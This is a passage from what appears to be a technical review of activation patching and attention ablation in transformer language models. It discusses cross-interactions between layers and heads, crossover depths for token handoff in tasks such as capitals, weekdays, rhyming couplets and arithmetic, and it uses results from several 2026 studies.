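Layers 17–20 account for half of the effect in the prefix sweep but less than a fifth in the suffix sweep. Each step in R switches one layer from reading the base prompt to reading the source prompt, while all earlier layers read the source prompt and all later ones read the base prompt. Each step in T − A makes the same switch while the earlier layers read the base prompt and the later ones read the source prompt. A layer's share therefore depends on the order in which the experiment adds the layers.

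The effects measured with a sliding window don't necessarily add up to the total effect. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that list sentences with made-up labels, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", and end with an unlabelled sentence and an arrow. The model has to infer what each label means from the examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class changed the model's preference for the right label by −0.23 nats (units of natural-log probability). They then kept the original prompt and copied in the changed prompt's keys and values at the label tokens, in one quarter of the layers at a time. From the earliest quarter to the latest, the effects were −0.02, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.04, which sum to −0.36.

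Gao and Gao conclude that in the middle layers, the label tokens hold the class of their sentences in a form that other positions read. The early layers have not written it yet, and the model has already read it by the late layers. This is a sound use of windows, but the four effects sum to −0.36, about one and a half times the effect of changing the sentence, so they can't be shares of that effect.

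### Why single-layer effects do not add up

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for patching several components at once. Let Y(C) be the output of the source run when every component in a set C has its base value, so that Y(∅) is the untouched source run. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(S)

The first sum runs over the components M in C, and NIE(M) is the effect of noising M alone. The second runs over every subset S of C with at least two members. Its terms are the cross-interactions:

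xINT(S) = − Σ (−1)^(|S|−|Q|) Y(Q), summed over all subsets Q of S

For two components M and N this reduces to

xINT(M, N) = Y(M) + Y(N) − Y(∅) − Y(M, N)

which is the amount by which the effect of noising N changes once M already has its base value. Since NIE = PIE + INT, the joint effect is a sum of pure indirect effects, individual interactions and cross-interactions.

The formula is an instance of inclusion–exclusion, the counting rule for overlapping sets, and it holds for any function of a set of components. It therefore gives the possible number of cross-interactions but not their size. Three layers can have four (three pairs and one triple), and twelve layers can have 4,083. The same rule works in the denoising direction with the layer switches as components. R(l) is then the sum of all terms that involve only layers up to l, A(l) is the sum of those that involve only later layers,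 and I(l) is the sum of those that involve layers on both sides of the boundary.

Cross-interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit show that adding up the heads' single effects can overstate or understate their joint effect. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds it (a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head). Noising either head interrupts the same chain, so adding their single effects counts that interruption twice. The sum is too small when it includes the backup name mover L10H2 and the main name movers, because noising L10H2 causes a drop of 0.05 logits on its own but 0.31 once the main name movers are disabled.

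Ablating more heads can even have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave the circuit's 26 heads their base outputs, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favor the correct answer by 1.44 logits while the circuit is intact, but favor the wrong answer once the circuit is ablated. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it isn't due to a few unusual prompts.

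The clearest measurements for layers come from Accordion, a 24-layer language model that can run layers 7 to 18 twice. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained it for *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*. On the second pass, a layer processes its own output and adds a further, scaled attention and feed-forward output to the residual stream. Starting with all twelve layers running twice, the researchers removed the second-pass outputs of chosen layers and let the rest of the network recompute. They then measured the rise in prediction loss on 1,800 held-out documents, in thousandths of a nat per token (millinats).

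| Layers whose second pass they removed | Joint effect | Sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 8.07 | 24.65 |
| 10–12 | 3.61 | 19.79 |
| 13–15 | 1.23 | 8.00 |
| 16–18 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.49 | 16.32 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.81 | 15.27 |
| All twelve | 13.38 | 53.3 |

Removing layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time does 7.94, 9.07 and 7.64 millinats of damage, respectively. Removing them together does 8.07 millinats, about a third of the sum and less than removing layer 8 alone. But the effects of removing layers 7, 11 and 15 are almost exactly additive, and removing those three does more damage than removing all twelve. Similarly, removing only the feed-forward part of layer 8's second pass does 10.23 millinats of damage, more than removing the whole pass.

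The joint effects of the four blocks of three neighbouring layers, however, sum to 13.16, close to the 13.38 for all twelve layers. A likely reason is that Accordion was trained in five settings, which repeat the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of these layers, so each setting repeats one more block than the last. Results for pairs of neighbouring layers fit this explanation. Layers 9 and 10 are in different blocks, as are layers 12 and 13. The joint effects of these two pairs are 97% and 87% of the sums of their single effects, against 47% to 77% for the three pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested within a block.

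Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they warn against attributing the differences in the table to distance, because the adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers. They also removed only the second passes, in a single trained model, so the figures don't apply to whole layers of an ordinary transformer. They do show that the total for one set of layers can be 13 or 53, depending on whether a researcher removes the layers together or adds up the effects of removing each one alone.

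The data also include a suffix sweep. Removing the second passes of layers 16–18, 13–18, 10–18 and 7–18 worsens the model's predictions by 0.25, 1.45, 5.01 and 13.38 millinats respectively. The model was trained on every setting in this sweep, but not on the combination left by removing layers 7, 11 and 15. An ordinary transformer has no such trained stopping points, so each stage of a sweep puts its later layers in a situation they were not trained for, which may account for part of the measured effect.

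### Results that hold in any transformer

Some outcomes of a patching experiment follow from the network's architecture, so a researcher can predict them without running the model. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) define a cut as a set of states that determines the output, given the inputs that both runs share, such as the weights, position indices and attention mask. They call two kinds of cut complete. The first consists of the states at all positions in a single layer, provided that the prompts have equal length and aligned positions and that each layer reads only the layer before it. The second is the last layer's output at the last position, from which the model computes the logits directly.

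Patching the whole state at a complete cut changes the output by exactly T. Everything after the cut depends only on the states at the cut and on the shared inputs. After the patch, those states are the source run's, so the network produces the source run's output, and the change from the base run is T by definition. Tanyel and Ayvaz use T as a reference for methods that train a direction to patch, since such methods can report effects above T. In ordinary patching, a score other than 100% at a complete cut means the code has a bug.

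The same reasoning applies to keys and values. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reversed the right answer. They then ran the original prompt, replacing the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer with those from the swapped prompt. This reproduced the whole change in preference, which was −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, −5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. They note that the match "only checks the harness", because any transformer would produce it.

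The argument is an induction over layers. Before the first layer, every position other than the label tokens has the same vector in both prompts, because it holds the same token in the same place. Suppose that after some layer all these positions have the states they would have in the exchanged prompt. In the next layer, each of them computes the same query as in the exchanged prompt. The keys and values it reads also match, at the non-label positions by assumption and at the label tokens because of the patch. Its attention output, MLP output and new state therefore match. The arrow at the end of the prompt is one of these positions, so the final prediction must match too.

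We can learn about the particular model only from a restricted patch. In SmolLM3, the keys and values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 alone account for −2.94 of the −5.55 nats. In Qwen3-4B, the values alone in layers 21–29 account for 86% of the change. The architecture does not require these results, because a model could have read the labels in its early layers.

It can be hard to recognise when an experiment's result follows from the model's architecture. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B in several ways to give the same answer whether or not the user suggests a wrong one. They computed the average shift that each kind of fine-tuning causes in an internal vector, added this shift to the original model, and recorded how the residual stream changed in later layers. They then repeated the run and subtracted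 the recorded change at one later layer, which they call a bus-block test. This removed nearly all of the effect on the answer, giving a "mediated fraction" near 1.0. They conclude that the residual stream transmits the effect.

The analyses use the final prompt token unless otherwise stated. If both the addition and the subtraction act only there, the fraction has to be 1 in any transformer. Earlier positions cannot attend to the final one, so the addition changes nothing elsewhere. Subtracting the change restores the original state there, so the network must produce the original answer. The test would be informative if the addition affected several positions and the subtraction affected only one of them.

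Another experiment by Gautam and colleagues avoids this problem. They copied the final token's residual state at layer 26 from a fine-tuned model into the original one. On prompts where only the fine-tuned model had resisted the wrong suggestion, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. The other positions kept their original states and the later layers their original weights, so the recovery could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

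The endpoints of the R(l) curve are also fixed in advance. Before the first layer, the answer position holds the same vector in both runs because the prompts share a final token, so R = 0 and A = T. After the last layer, there is no attention left to read from any position, so A = 0, and the answer position is a complete cut, so R = T. The curve therefore goes from 0 to T in every transformer, even an untrained one with random weights, as long as the two prompts lead to different outputs, so it is not a discovery that the answer position ends up carrying the answer. Models and tasks can differ in the depth at which the curve rises, the number of layers the rise takes and its shape.

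Prompts that differ in their final token give a different curve. If they differ only there, all other positions are identical in the two runs, so A = 0 and R = T at every layer. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, ran an experiment of this kind on 45 two-layer models with 4,051 parameters each. The models predict the next symbol in groups of three symbols that share a hidden cause. The base and source sequences end in groups that agree up to the last token. The researchers patched single terms of the residual stream at that token.

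In each model, patching the output of one attention layer recovered much of the difference in logits, and patching the other recovered almost none. Since patching the first of these layers did not recover all of the difference, the researchers inferred that the skip connection, the vector that passes around the attention sublayer, carries some of it. A score below 1 doesn't prove this, because the attention output might only work in combination with the rest. They therefore patched the skip connection alone, which recovered 0.469 of the difference.

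These scores do not separate the effect into its carried and read-later parts, because an attention sublayer's output includes what a position reads from itself. The two groups agree before the last token, and drawing the earlier part of the source sequence independently did not change the recovery from attention, so the difference in the attention output must come from the last token attending to itself. Attention and the skip connection are two routes from the same token, and both belong to R. The score of an attention sublayer therefore measures something different from A(l).

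R(l) is fixed at its two ends, but between them it can fall below 0 or exceed T. The answer position at a middle layer is a partial cut, since the output also depends on what attention reads from other positions, and no theorem limits the effect of patching a partial cut. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at those two words recovered 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so the mixture of source and base states moved the answer further than the complete source prompt did. This happened in one of the seven models they tested.

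If the same thing happens at the answer position, A(l) + I(l) is negative, so the source content at the other positions moves the answer back towards the base. R(l) then has to fall before the last layer. A curve like this can rise above a threshold such as 90% of T, drop below it and rise above it again, so "the layer at which R reaches 90%" may not be unique.

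## Handoff as a change in which token controls the answer

R(l) and A(l) divide the grid into the answer position and everything else, so they can't show whether later attention still reads the token where the information entered the prompt or reads a copy at a token between there and the answer position. To find out, researchers patch one position at a time and compare the curves.

### Crossover depth

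Let E(p, l) be the effect of copying only position p's state from the source run into the base run at layer l, as a share of the total effect T. Suppose the prompts differ at a source position s, and d is a later position. In the early layers, patching s changes the answer and patching d does nothing. The crossover depth is the first layer at which d has the larger effect and that effect is substantial:

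l× = min { l : E(d, l) > E(s, l) and E(d, l) ≥ τ }

The threshold τ, say 0.5, keeps small fluctuations between two curves near zero from counting as a handoff. This formula isn't standard, and researchers often read the crossing off a plot. These invented values illustrate some forms the curves can take:

| Pattern | Patched position | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
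| Sharp | s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | d | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradual | s | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gap | s | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | d | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| No crossing | s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| | d | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The sharp and gradual patterns both have a crossover depth of 20, but the number is much less reliable for the gradual one because a small measurement error could move it to layer 16. A gradual average can also hide sharp handoffs that happen at different depths for different prompts. Only a separate curve for each prompt would show them. If the curves overlap for many layers, it is more informative to report both the depth where E(s, l) falls below a chosen level and the depth where E(d, l) rises above it.

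In the gap pattern, neither position has much effect between layers 16 and 20. The information may have moved to a third token, or several tokens may hold it, so that patching one leaves contradictory copies at the others. Patching the candidate tokens one at a time and then in groups can distinguish these cases. When the curves never cross, l× is undefined, and d does not take over from s.

If s and d are sets of positions that together include every position whose state differs between the runs, denoising one set produces the same run as noising the other. Their curves therefore contain the same information. If the measure is the logit difference, the two shares add up to exactly 1, so patching every pair in both directions and averaging the results gives two mirror-image curves that cross at 0.5.

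### Capitals in Gemma-3-4B

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) present a viewer that lets a user decode or edit the model's state at any position and layer. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer chat model from Google. One kind of prompt gives five examples of countries and their capitals and ends with "Q: Russia" and, on a new line, "A:". They replaced the state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. The model answered Tokyo when they did this at layer 21 or below, and Moscow from layer 22 on.

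They place the handoff at the depth where copying all the states after the country starts to work better than copying the country's own state, measured on 20 pairs of countries. Since the prompts are identical before the country's name, the country's position and the later positions together form a complete cut. The curves for the two kinds of copying had to cross somewhere, and only the depth of the crossing depends on the model. The later states include those at the line break and the "A" as well as the colon, which is the answer position, so the comparison doesn't show that control passed directly to the colon.

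Zahedi and colleagues patched the answer position alone for questions that take two steps, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The source prompt names another city, such as Oakland. Copying the city token's state changes the answer up to layer 24, and copying the last token's state changes it from layer 25. The handoff is about three layers deeper than for countries in the same model. The extra step may be the reason, but the prompts also differ in format, and only the country prompt includes examples.

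A crossover shows that control has moved, but not what information moved with it. The model might work out "Austin" from "Texas" at the last token, or it might have already worked out the capital before the information gets there. To tell which, Zahedi and colleagues edited only the part of a hidden state that represents Texas, replacing it with California. They took the directions for the two words from the J-lens, a method that estimates how small changes at a layer affect the output on average. At the city token in layer 21, such edits produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last token they did so in at most 8%, even though "Texas" is readable there. The researchers conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token.

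That conclusion is less secure than the crossover. The J-lens direction is an average over many contexts, and it may not match the way the last token encodes the state. The researchers found a similar mismatch on prompts for antonyms and French translations, where editing the word along its J-lens direction almost never worked, but copying the word's whole state worked in 80–88% of cases.

### Weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B

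Different variables in one task can move at different depths. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The answer depends on an offset (two) and an input day (Monday). Suppose that the source prompt is this one and the base prompt asks for four days after Thursday. The result of patching the last token then depends on what its state holds:

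| What the patch transfers | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Monday (Thursday + 4) |
| The offset only | Saturday (Thursday + 2) |
| The input day only | Friday (Monday + 4) |
| Both, or the finished result | Wednesday (Monday + 2) |

Feucht and colleagues patched whole states on 4,096 prompt pairs. At layer 15, patching the last token transferred only the offset 81% of the time. The source prompt's own answer appeared only from about layer 18 onward. Patching the input day's token stopped working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Tests on months and hours gave similar results.

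Counting only source answers would put the handoff at layer 18 and miss that the offset had moved three layers earlier. It also wouldn't show whether the last token at layer 18 held the result or just the input day and the offset, because the answer is Wednesday in either case. Whole-state patching at the last token can't transfer the input day alone, because the offset is already there by the time the day arrives.

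The researchers separated the variables with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that patching only along them transfers one chosen variable. For weekdays, eight directions were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching along them transferred the input day on 98.7% of test pairs and the offset on 98.5%. Just after that MLP, a different set of directions transferred the result on 98.3%. For months, the success rate for the input fell by about 80 percentage points across the MLP. So the offset reaches the last token around layer 15 and the day probably within layer 18, whose MLP then combines them. Because the directions are trained to transfer a variable, these percentages show that the variable is separable at that depth, but they don't measure how much of the model's normal computation passes along them.

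### Why an intermediate token is a stronger finding

If d is the answer position, the two curves have to cross, because the architecture fixes their endpoints as it does for R(l). We therefore can't learn anything about a particular model from the fact that it eventually hands off to that position.

For a token between s and the answer position, the architecture instead fixes both ends of the curve at zero. Patching the token before the first layer has no effect on the answer because its vector is the same in both runs. Patching it after the last layer has no effect because no other position can read it. The curve can also stay at zero in between. For it to rise, the intermediate token must collect the information from s, and later positions must rely on this copy even though the original at s is still available and, in the patched run, contradicts it. A model doesn't have to work this way,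 so a rise is informative.

Steering effects at the last token can easily mislead. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, studied small open models on poems that stop just before a rhyme. He added vectors that promote a particular rhyming word, at one prompt position at a time. In all 247 cases with a detectable effect, only the last position mattered. But vectors for randomly chosen features also promoted their own associated words at the last position, in 10 of 10 draws in Gemma 2 2B and 9 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B. These random effects were far weaker, so the strength of the rhyme effect is some evidence about the rhyme features. Its location reveals little about them, because almost any vector has its most direct influence on the next word at the last position.

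### Rhyming couplets in Gemma-3-27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a handoff to an intermediate token in rhyming couplets. The first line ends in a rhyme word, a comma and a newline, and the model has to end the second line with a rhyme. The newline is an obvious place for a model to store the planned rhyme. In a 2025 study that Jacopin summarises, Anthropic researchers found features for candidate rhyme words at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding a feature for another word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of 25 poems.

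Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict, from the state at the newline, the rhyming word that the model would produce an average of eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes that predict eight tokens ahead do no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline probes did far better than that, and much better than probes on the first tokens of the second line. In Gemma-3, the newline's largest accuracy advantage over the first generated token grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The advantage was also clear in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the intervals included zero for models in those families with up to 8B parameters.

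Next, Ma and Rui patched whole states between pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word. In one pair, the base prompt's first line ends in "silent doom" and the source prompt's in "silent dread". Both continue with "when suddenly they", and a successful patch made the model write "heard a creaking bed". They used five such pairs, generated 20 completions per pair at each layer, and counted how many ended in a rhyme for the source prompt's rhyme word.

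In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word is very effective in the early layers, but its effect drops sharply around layer 30. Patching the newline becomes effective at the same depth and peaks at layer 33, with a rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Patching the comma between the two tokens has almost no effect at any layer, so the comma isn't a stage in the handoff.

The other thirteen models they tested show no such handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word stays effective throughout the sweep while the newline stays near zero. (The rhyme word's effect must vanish by the very last layer, since no attention follows it.) Replacing a token's state in all layers at once gives these rates of rhyming with the source prompt:

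| Model | Rhyme word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

For the newline, no model other than Gemma-3-27B exceeds 7%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore hold rhyme information at the newline, but it has almost no influence on the rhyme they produce. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may simply attend to the rhyme word and pick up its sound, with nothing later reading it from there.

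Tokenisation doesn't explain the difference between the families. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and the newline as one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma-3 models show no handoff even though they separate them too.

### Which heads carry the rhyme to the newline

Patching one attention head at a time at the newline, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui therefore ranked the heads in those layers by their attention weight from the newline to the rhyme word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 have weights of about 0.95 to 0.99. They then patched the top-ranked heads together, replacing their outputs at the newline with those from the source run. Patching up to three heads left the rate of source rhymes near zero. Patching five raised it to 46%, about three quarters of the 63% from replacing the whole state at the best layer.

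A head's output in the source run can reflect more than the rhyme word it reads, because the newline's state, from which the head computes its query, also differs between the runs. The researchers used path patching to isolate the route from the rhyme word through the heads to the newline. First, they ran the base prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced and saved each head's output at the newline. Then they ran the base prompt again, changing only those outputs to the saved ones. Patching five heads this way gave a rate of 57%, or 90% of the whole-state rate. Patching random sets of heads, control sets based on the comma, or MLP outputs at the newline gave zero.

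This is good evidence that the five heads can move the rhyme to the newline, but not that they are the only ones that do. Attention weight measures how much a head reads from a token but not how much it writes, so a head with a weight of 0.4 and a large value vector may contribute more than one with a weight of 0.99. Ma and Rui also did not consider heads outside layers 27 to 45. All their head tests run in the denoising direction, which doesn't show that the model needs these heads. To show that, they would have to disable the heads in a normal run and check whether the newline loses its influence.

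The jump in rhyme count between three and five heads doesn't necessarily mean that the last two are special, because a rhyme count, like exact-answer accuracy, can jump even when the logits change gradually. The heads may instead depend on one another. Measuring the logits of the competing rhyme words would help decide between these explanations.

### How far five prompt pairs can support the result

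Twenty completions are enough to estimate the rate for one prompt pair fairly well, but five pairs are too few to generalize from with much confidence. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui rightly treat pairs rather than completions as the independent units, and compute their interval by resampling whole pairs 10,000 times. However, five pairs allow only 126 different resamples, and none of them can contain a kind of couplet missing from the original five. The peak of 0.63 is also biased upwards because it is the highest rate among many layers tested on the same data.

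The figures for the heads have the same weakness. With path patching, sets of five to nine heads gave rates between 44% and 57%, and the set of five happened to give the highest. The 90% figure is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and its interval extends past 100%. The difference between 46% and 57% may therefore be noise.

The existence of the handoff is better supported than its size. Patching the newline in all layers requires no choice of layer and still gives 67%. Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment with steering vectors, which are differences between the average states for two rhyme families. They estimated these from 100 prompts per family for ten families. When they added the vectors in Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word again lost its influence near layer 30 while the newline gained it, and success rates at the newline were 0.85 to 0.95 in layers 30 to 40. The newline remained ineffective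 in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found similar results in separate experiments in *What's the plan?*. Steering at the first line's rhyme word worked in all 23 models they tested, but steering at the newline after it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The handoff also doesn't seem to depend on model size alone, since Gemma2 9B has it and the larger Gemma3 12B does not.

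Two other studies fit the negative results. Jacopin replaced the newline's entire state, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the state from a poem that differed only in the rhyme word before the newline. The next line took the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference well within chance. The newline states differed between the poems, so this small model also encodes something about the rhyme word there without using it for the rhyme. The test has many more completions than Ma and Rui's but hardly more variety, because the 1,260 lines come from only seven combinations of prompts.

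*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced the features that lead Qwen3 to the rhyming word. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the approaching line end make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Looking up the rhyme this late reduces the need to prepare a copy at the newline.

### When two tokens hold the same information

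Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline only partly replaces the rhyme word. When Maar and colleagues masked attention to either token alone, the model still rhymed well, but it didn't when they masked both. The two tokens are therefore partly redundant, in the sense used earlier for attention heads. Ma and Rui's patch shows that changing the newline is often enough to redirect the rhyme, but the model can still rhyme without attending to the newline.

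In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read the rhyme during the second line. Both attend to the rhyme word and the newline. In four couplets, giving only these two heads their outputs from the steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering vector's effect on the logit difference. Steering only the newline leaves the old rhyme available to these heads at the rhyme word. The researchers suggest this is why steering at the newline works slightly less well than steering at the rhyme word.

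## Handoff as the point after which attention is no longer needed

Whole-state patching leaves attention running in later layers. When both prompts are sums in the same template, those layers can still attend to the plus sign, the word "Calculate" and the start-of-text marker, which are identical in the two runs. A patch may therefore transfer the source answer completely even though the model still depends on later attention. To test for this dependence, researchers disable attention from a chosen layer through the last one. If the model still produces the answer, the state at the answer position and the remaining MLPs were enough to produce it.

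### The criterion and the procedure

Count the layers of a model from 1 to L. Let Acc(s) be the accuracy when attention is off in layers s to L, and Acc₀ the accuracy of the unmodified model. With a tolerance ε, such as 0.01, the handoff criterion is

s* = min { s : Acc(s′) ≥ (1 − ε) · Acc₀ for every s′ from s to L }

If even the last layer's attention matters, no start layer qualifies and we can set s* to L+1. The formula includes every later start layer because disabling fewer layers sometimes does more damage, as the removals in Accordion showed. The procedure, cumulative attention ablation, has five steps:

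1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and record its answers.
2. Choose the tolerance and the way of disabling attention before looking at any results.
3. Disable attention in the last layer only, leaving its MLP and the residual stream in place, and measure accuracy.
4. Repeat with the last two layers, the last three, and so on down to layer 1. In each run, the MLPs recompute their outputs from the altered states.
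5. Going down from the last layer, find the first start layer at which accuracy drops below the tolerance. The next layer up is s*.

Layer s*−1 is then the last layer whose attention the model needs, and the handoff is complete in the state after that layer. This can easily cause off-by-one errors when comparing methods. If attention in layer 17 makes the transfer, patching the answer position first works on the state after layer 17, but the earliest layer from which attention can be ablated without harm is layer 18.

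For a single next-token prediction, zeroing attention outputs from layer s on at every position has the same effect as zeroing them only at the answer position. In both cases, the answer position no longer reads the other positions, so changes to them in those layers can't affect the prediction.

### Three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B

Yan applied patching and cumulative ablation to the running example's template in Llama-3-8B. The patching results are the share of runs in which the model outputs the source prompt's sum, and the ablation results are accuracy on prompts that the unmodified model answers correctly.

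| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the last token's state, layers 0–16 | 0% |
| Copy the last token's state, layers 17–32 | 100% |
| Copy all other states, layers 0–16 | about 99% |
| Copy all other states, layers 17–32 | about 0% |
| Zero attention in layers 17–32 | about 0% |
| Zero attention in layers 18–32 | at least 99.9% |

The paper's text says that ablation starting at layer 17 or later leaves accuracy essentially unchanged, but the second-to-last row of the table gives about 0% for layers 17–32. The text also places the boundary near layer 16 in some passages and near layer 17 in others. These discrepancies may come from inconsistent layer numbering, since the main text numbers the layers from 1 to 32 while the appendix numbering ends at 31.

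The numbers in the tables are consistent with one another if attention in layer 17 makes the transfer. After layer 16, the last token doesn't yet hold the transferred information, so copying its state has no effect. Copying the other positions does have an effect, because layer 17 then reads the source prompt's numbers from them. After layer 17, copying the last token's state has an effect and copying the other positions doesn't, so the crossover depth is 17. Zeroing attention from layer 17 onward removes the transfer, but zeroing it from layer 18 onward doesn't, because the transfer has already happened. By the criterion above, s* is 18.

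Unlike the patches, the ablation can also show that from layer 18 on, the model doesn't need to attend again to the plus sign or anything else the prompts share. The remaining 15 layers can finish the answer with their MLPs alone.

The layers after the handoff still have computation to do. Yan tried to change one digit of the result by editing the last token's state, for example turning 423 into 453. The edit subtracts a direction for the tens digit 2 and adds one for the tens digit 5, where each direction is the average state for sums with that tens digit minus the average for other sums. The edit worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. It failed when they came from sums with a different hundreds digit, but applying a learned rotation to those directions largely restored their effect, while random rotations did not.

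These directions also change with depth. For the sum of the two ones digits, the average cosine similarity between directions learned in different contexts fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28, but after rotation it was still 0.99. The last token's state therefore keeps changing in an orderly way long after attention is no longer needed.

Yan tested one model on one task with single-token answers and warns that later tokens of a longer answer could require attention again.

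### A two-layer window for mental arithmetic

Mamidanna and colleagues studied the same model on sums such as A+B+C, with operands from 0 to 100. They restricted early attention as well as late attention, which lets them say something about where the addition takes place. Their reduced model runs in three stages:

- In the waiting stage, the context-aware mean ablation described earlier ensures that no token holds information about another operand.
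- In the transfer stage, attention-based peeking, a restriction on which positions a token may attend to, allows only the last token to read the others. Every other token can attend only to itself and the first token.
- In the final stage, the last token also attends only to itself and the first token.

They lengthened the waiting stage until performance collapsed, then shortened the transfer stage. Waiting can last through layer 15, and the transfer needs only layers 16 and 17 (numbered here from 1, though they count from 0). On A+B+C, the reduced model got 99.5% of the prompts right that the full model gets right, which is their measure of faithfulness.

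In the reduced model, an operand's token can't add the numbers before passing them on, because the waiting stage erases any partial sum and the later masks prevent a new one from forming there. The last token has to collect the operands and add them. Since the reduced model works so well, Llama-3-8B can do the sum this way. The unrestricted model may still form partial sums elsewhere, but they aren't necessary for the sum.

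Very few of the 64 attention heads in layers 16 and 17 are important. Mamidanna and colleagues removed heads one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. With 59 heads removed, the model still solved 95.5% of the A+B+C prompts, compared with 98.8% for the full model. Three of the five remaining heads attend mainly to the first, second and third operands respectively.

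To find when the correct answer becomes readable, the researchers used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's output matrix as though it were the final state. The answer began to appear regularly among the top three tokens only around layer 25, about eight layers after the transfer.

In both studies, layer 17 is the last layer whose attention matters, which supports Yan's tables over the accompanying text. The results for layer 16 agree less well. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking the last token's attention in layer 16 alone caused a large drop on every task. If layer 16 had already moved an operand in Yan's prompts, copying the other positions after that layer should often produce a mixture of the two sums, because the last token would still hold one of the base prompt's numbers. Instead, the model output the source sum about 99% of the time. Layer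 16 might read something that all of Yan's prompts share, or layer 17 might override what layer 16 brought. The two studies also used different prompts, so the transfer may take one layer in one case and two in the other.

The researchers chose the two-layer window for A+B+C and then applied it unchanged to other tasks:

| Task in Llama-3-8B | Accuracy of the full model | Faithfulness of the reduced model |
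|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A−B−C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A−B+C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A+B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A×B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem, addition | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program, addition | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The word problem has the form "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", and the Python program assigns the numbers to variables and prints their sum. The full model solves almost all of these, and the reduced model solves almost none.

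The reduced model imposes all its restrictions at once, and any of them could explain the last two rows, so those rows don't establish that word problems need late attention. In a word problem, an early layer may have to mark a number's token as the count of Jane's cookies, which the waiting stage forbids. To find s* for word problems, a researcher would have to disable only the late attention. A low score for A×B is also ambiguous, because another window might suit multiplication better.

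The boundaries were less distinct in older models. Pythia-6.9B's reduced version needed seven transfer layers and still kept only 62% of the correct answers for A+B. GPT-J-6B's needed eight and kept only 65%.

### What else the ablation removes

"Disabling attention" covers several interventions that do different things to the network. Suppose that a head at the answer position gives half of its weight to the first token, 0.3 to "303", and 0.1 each to the equals sign and to itself. These are the weights with which each position's value vector enters the head's output:

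| Intervention | First token | Answer position | "=" | "303" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Zero the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask "303" before the softmax | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
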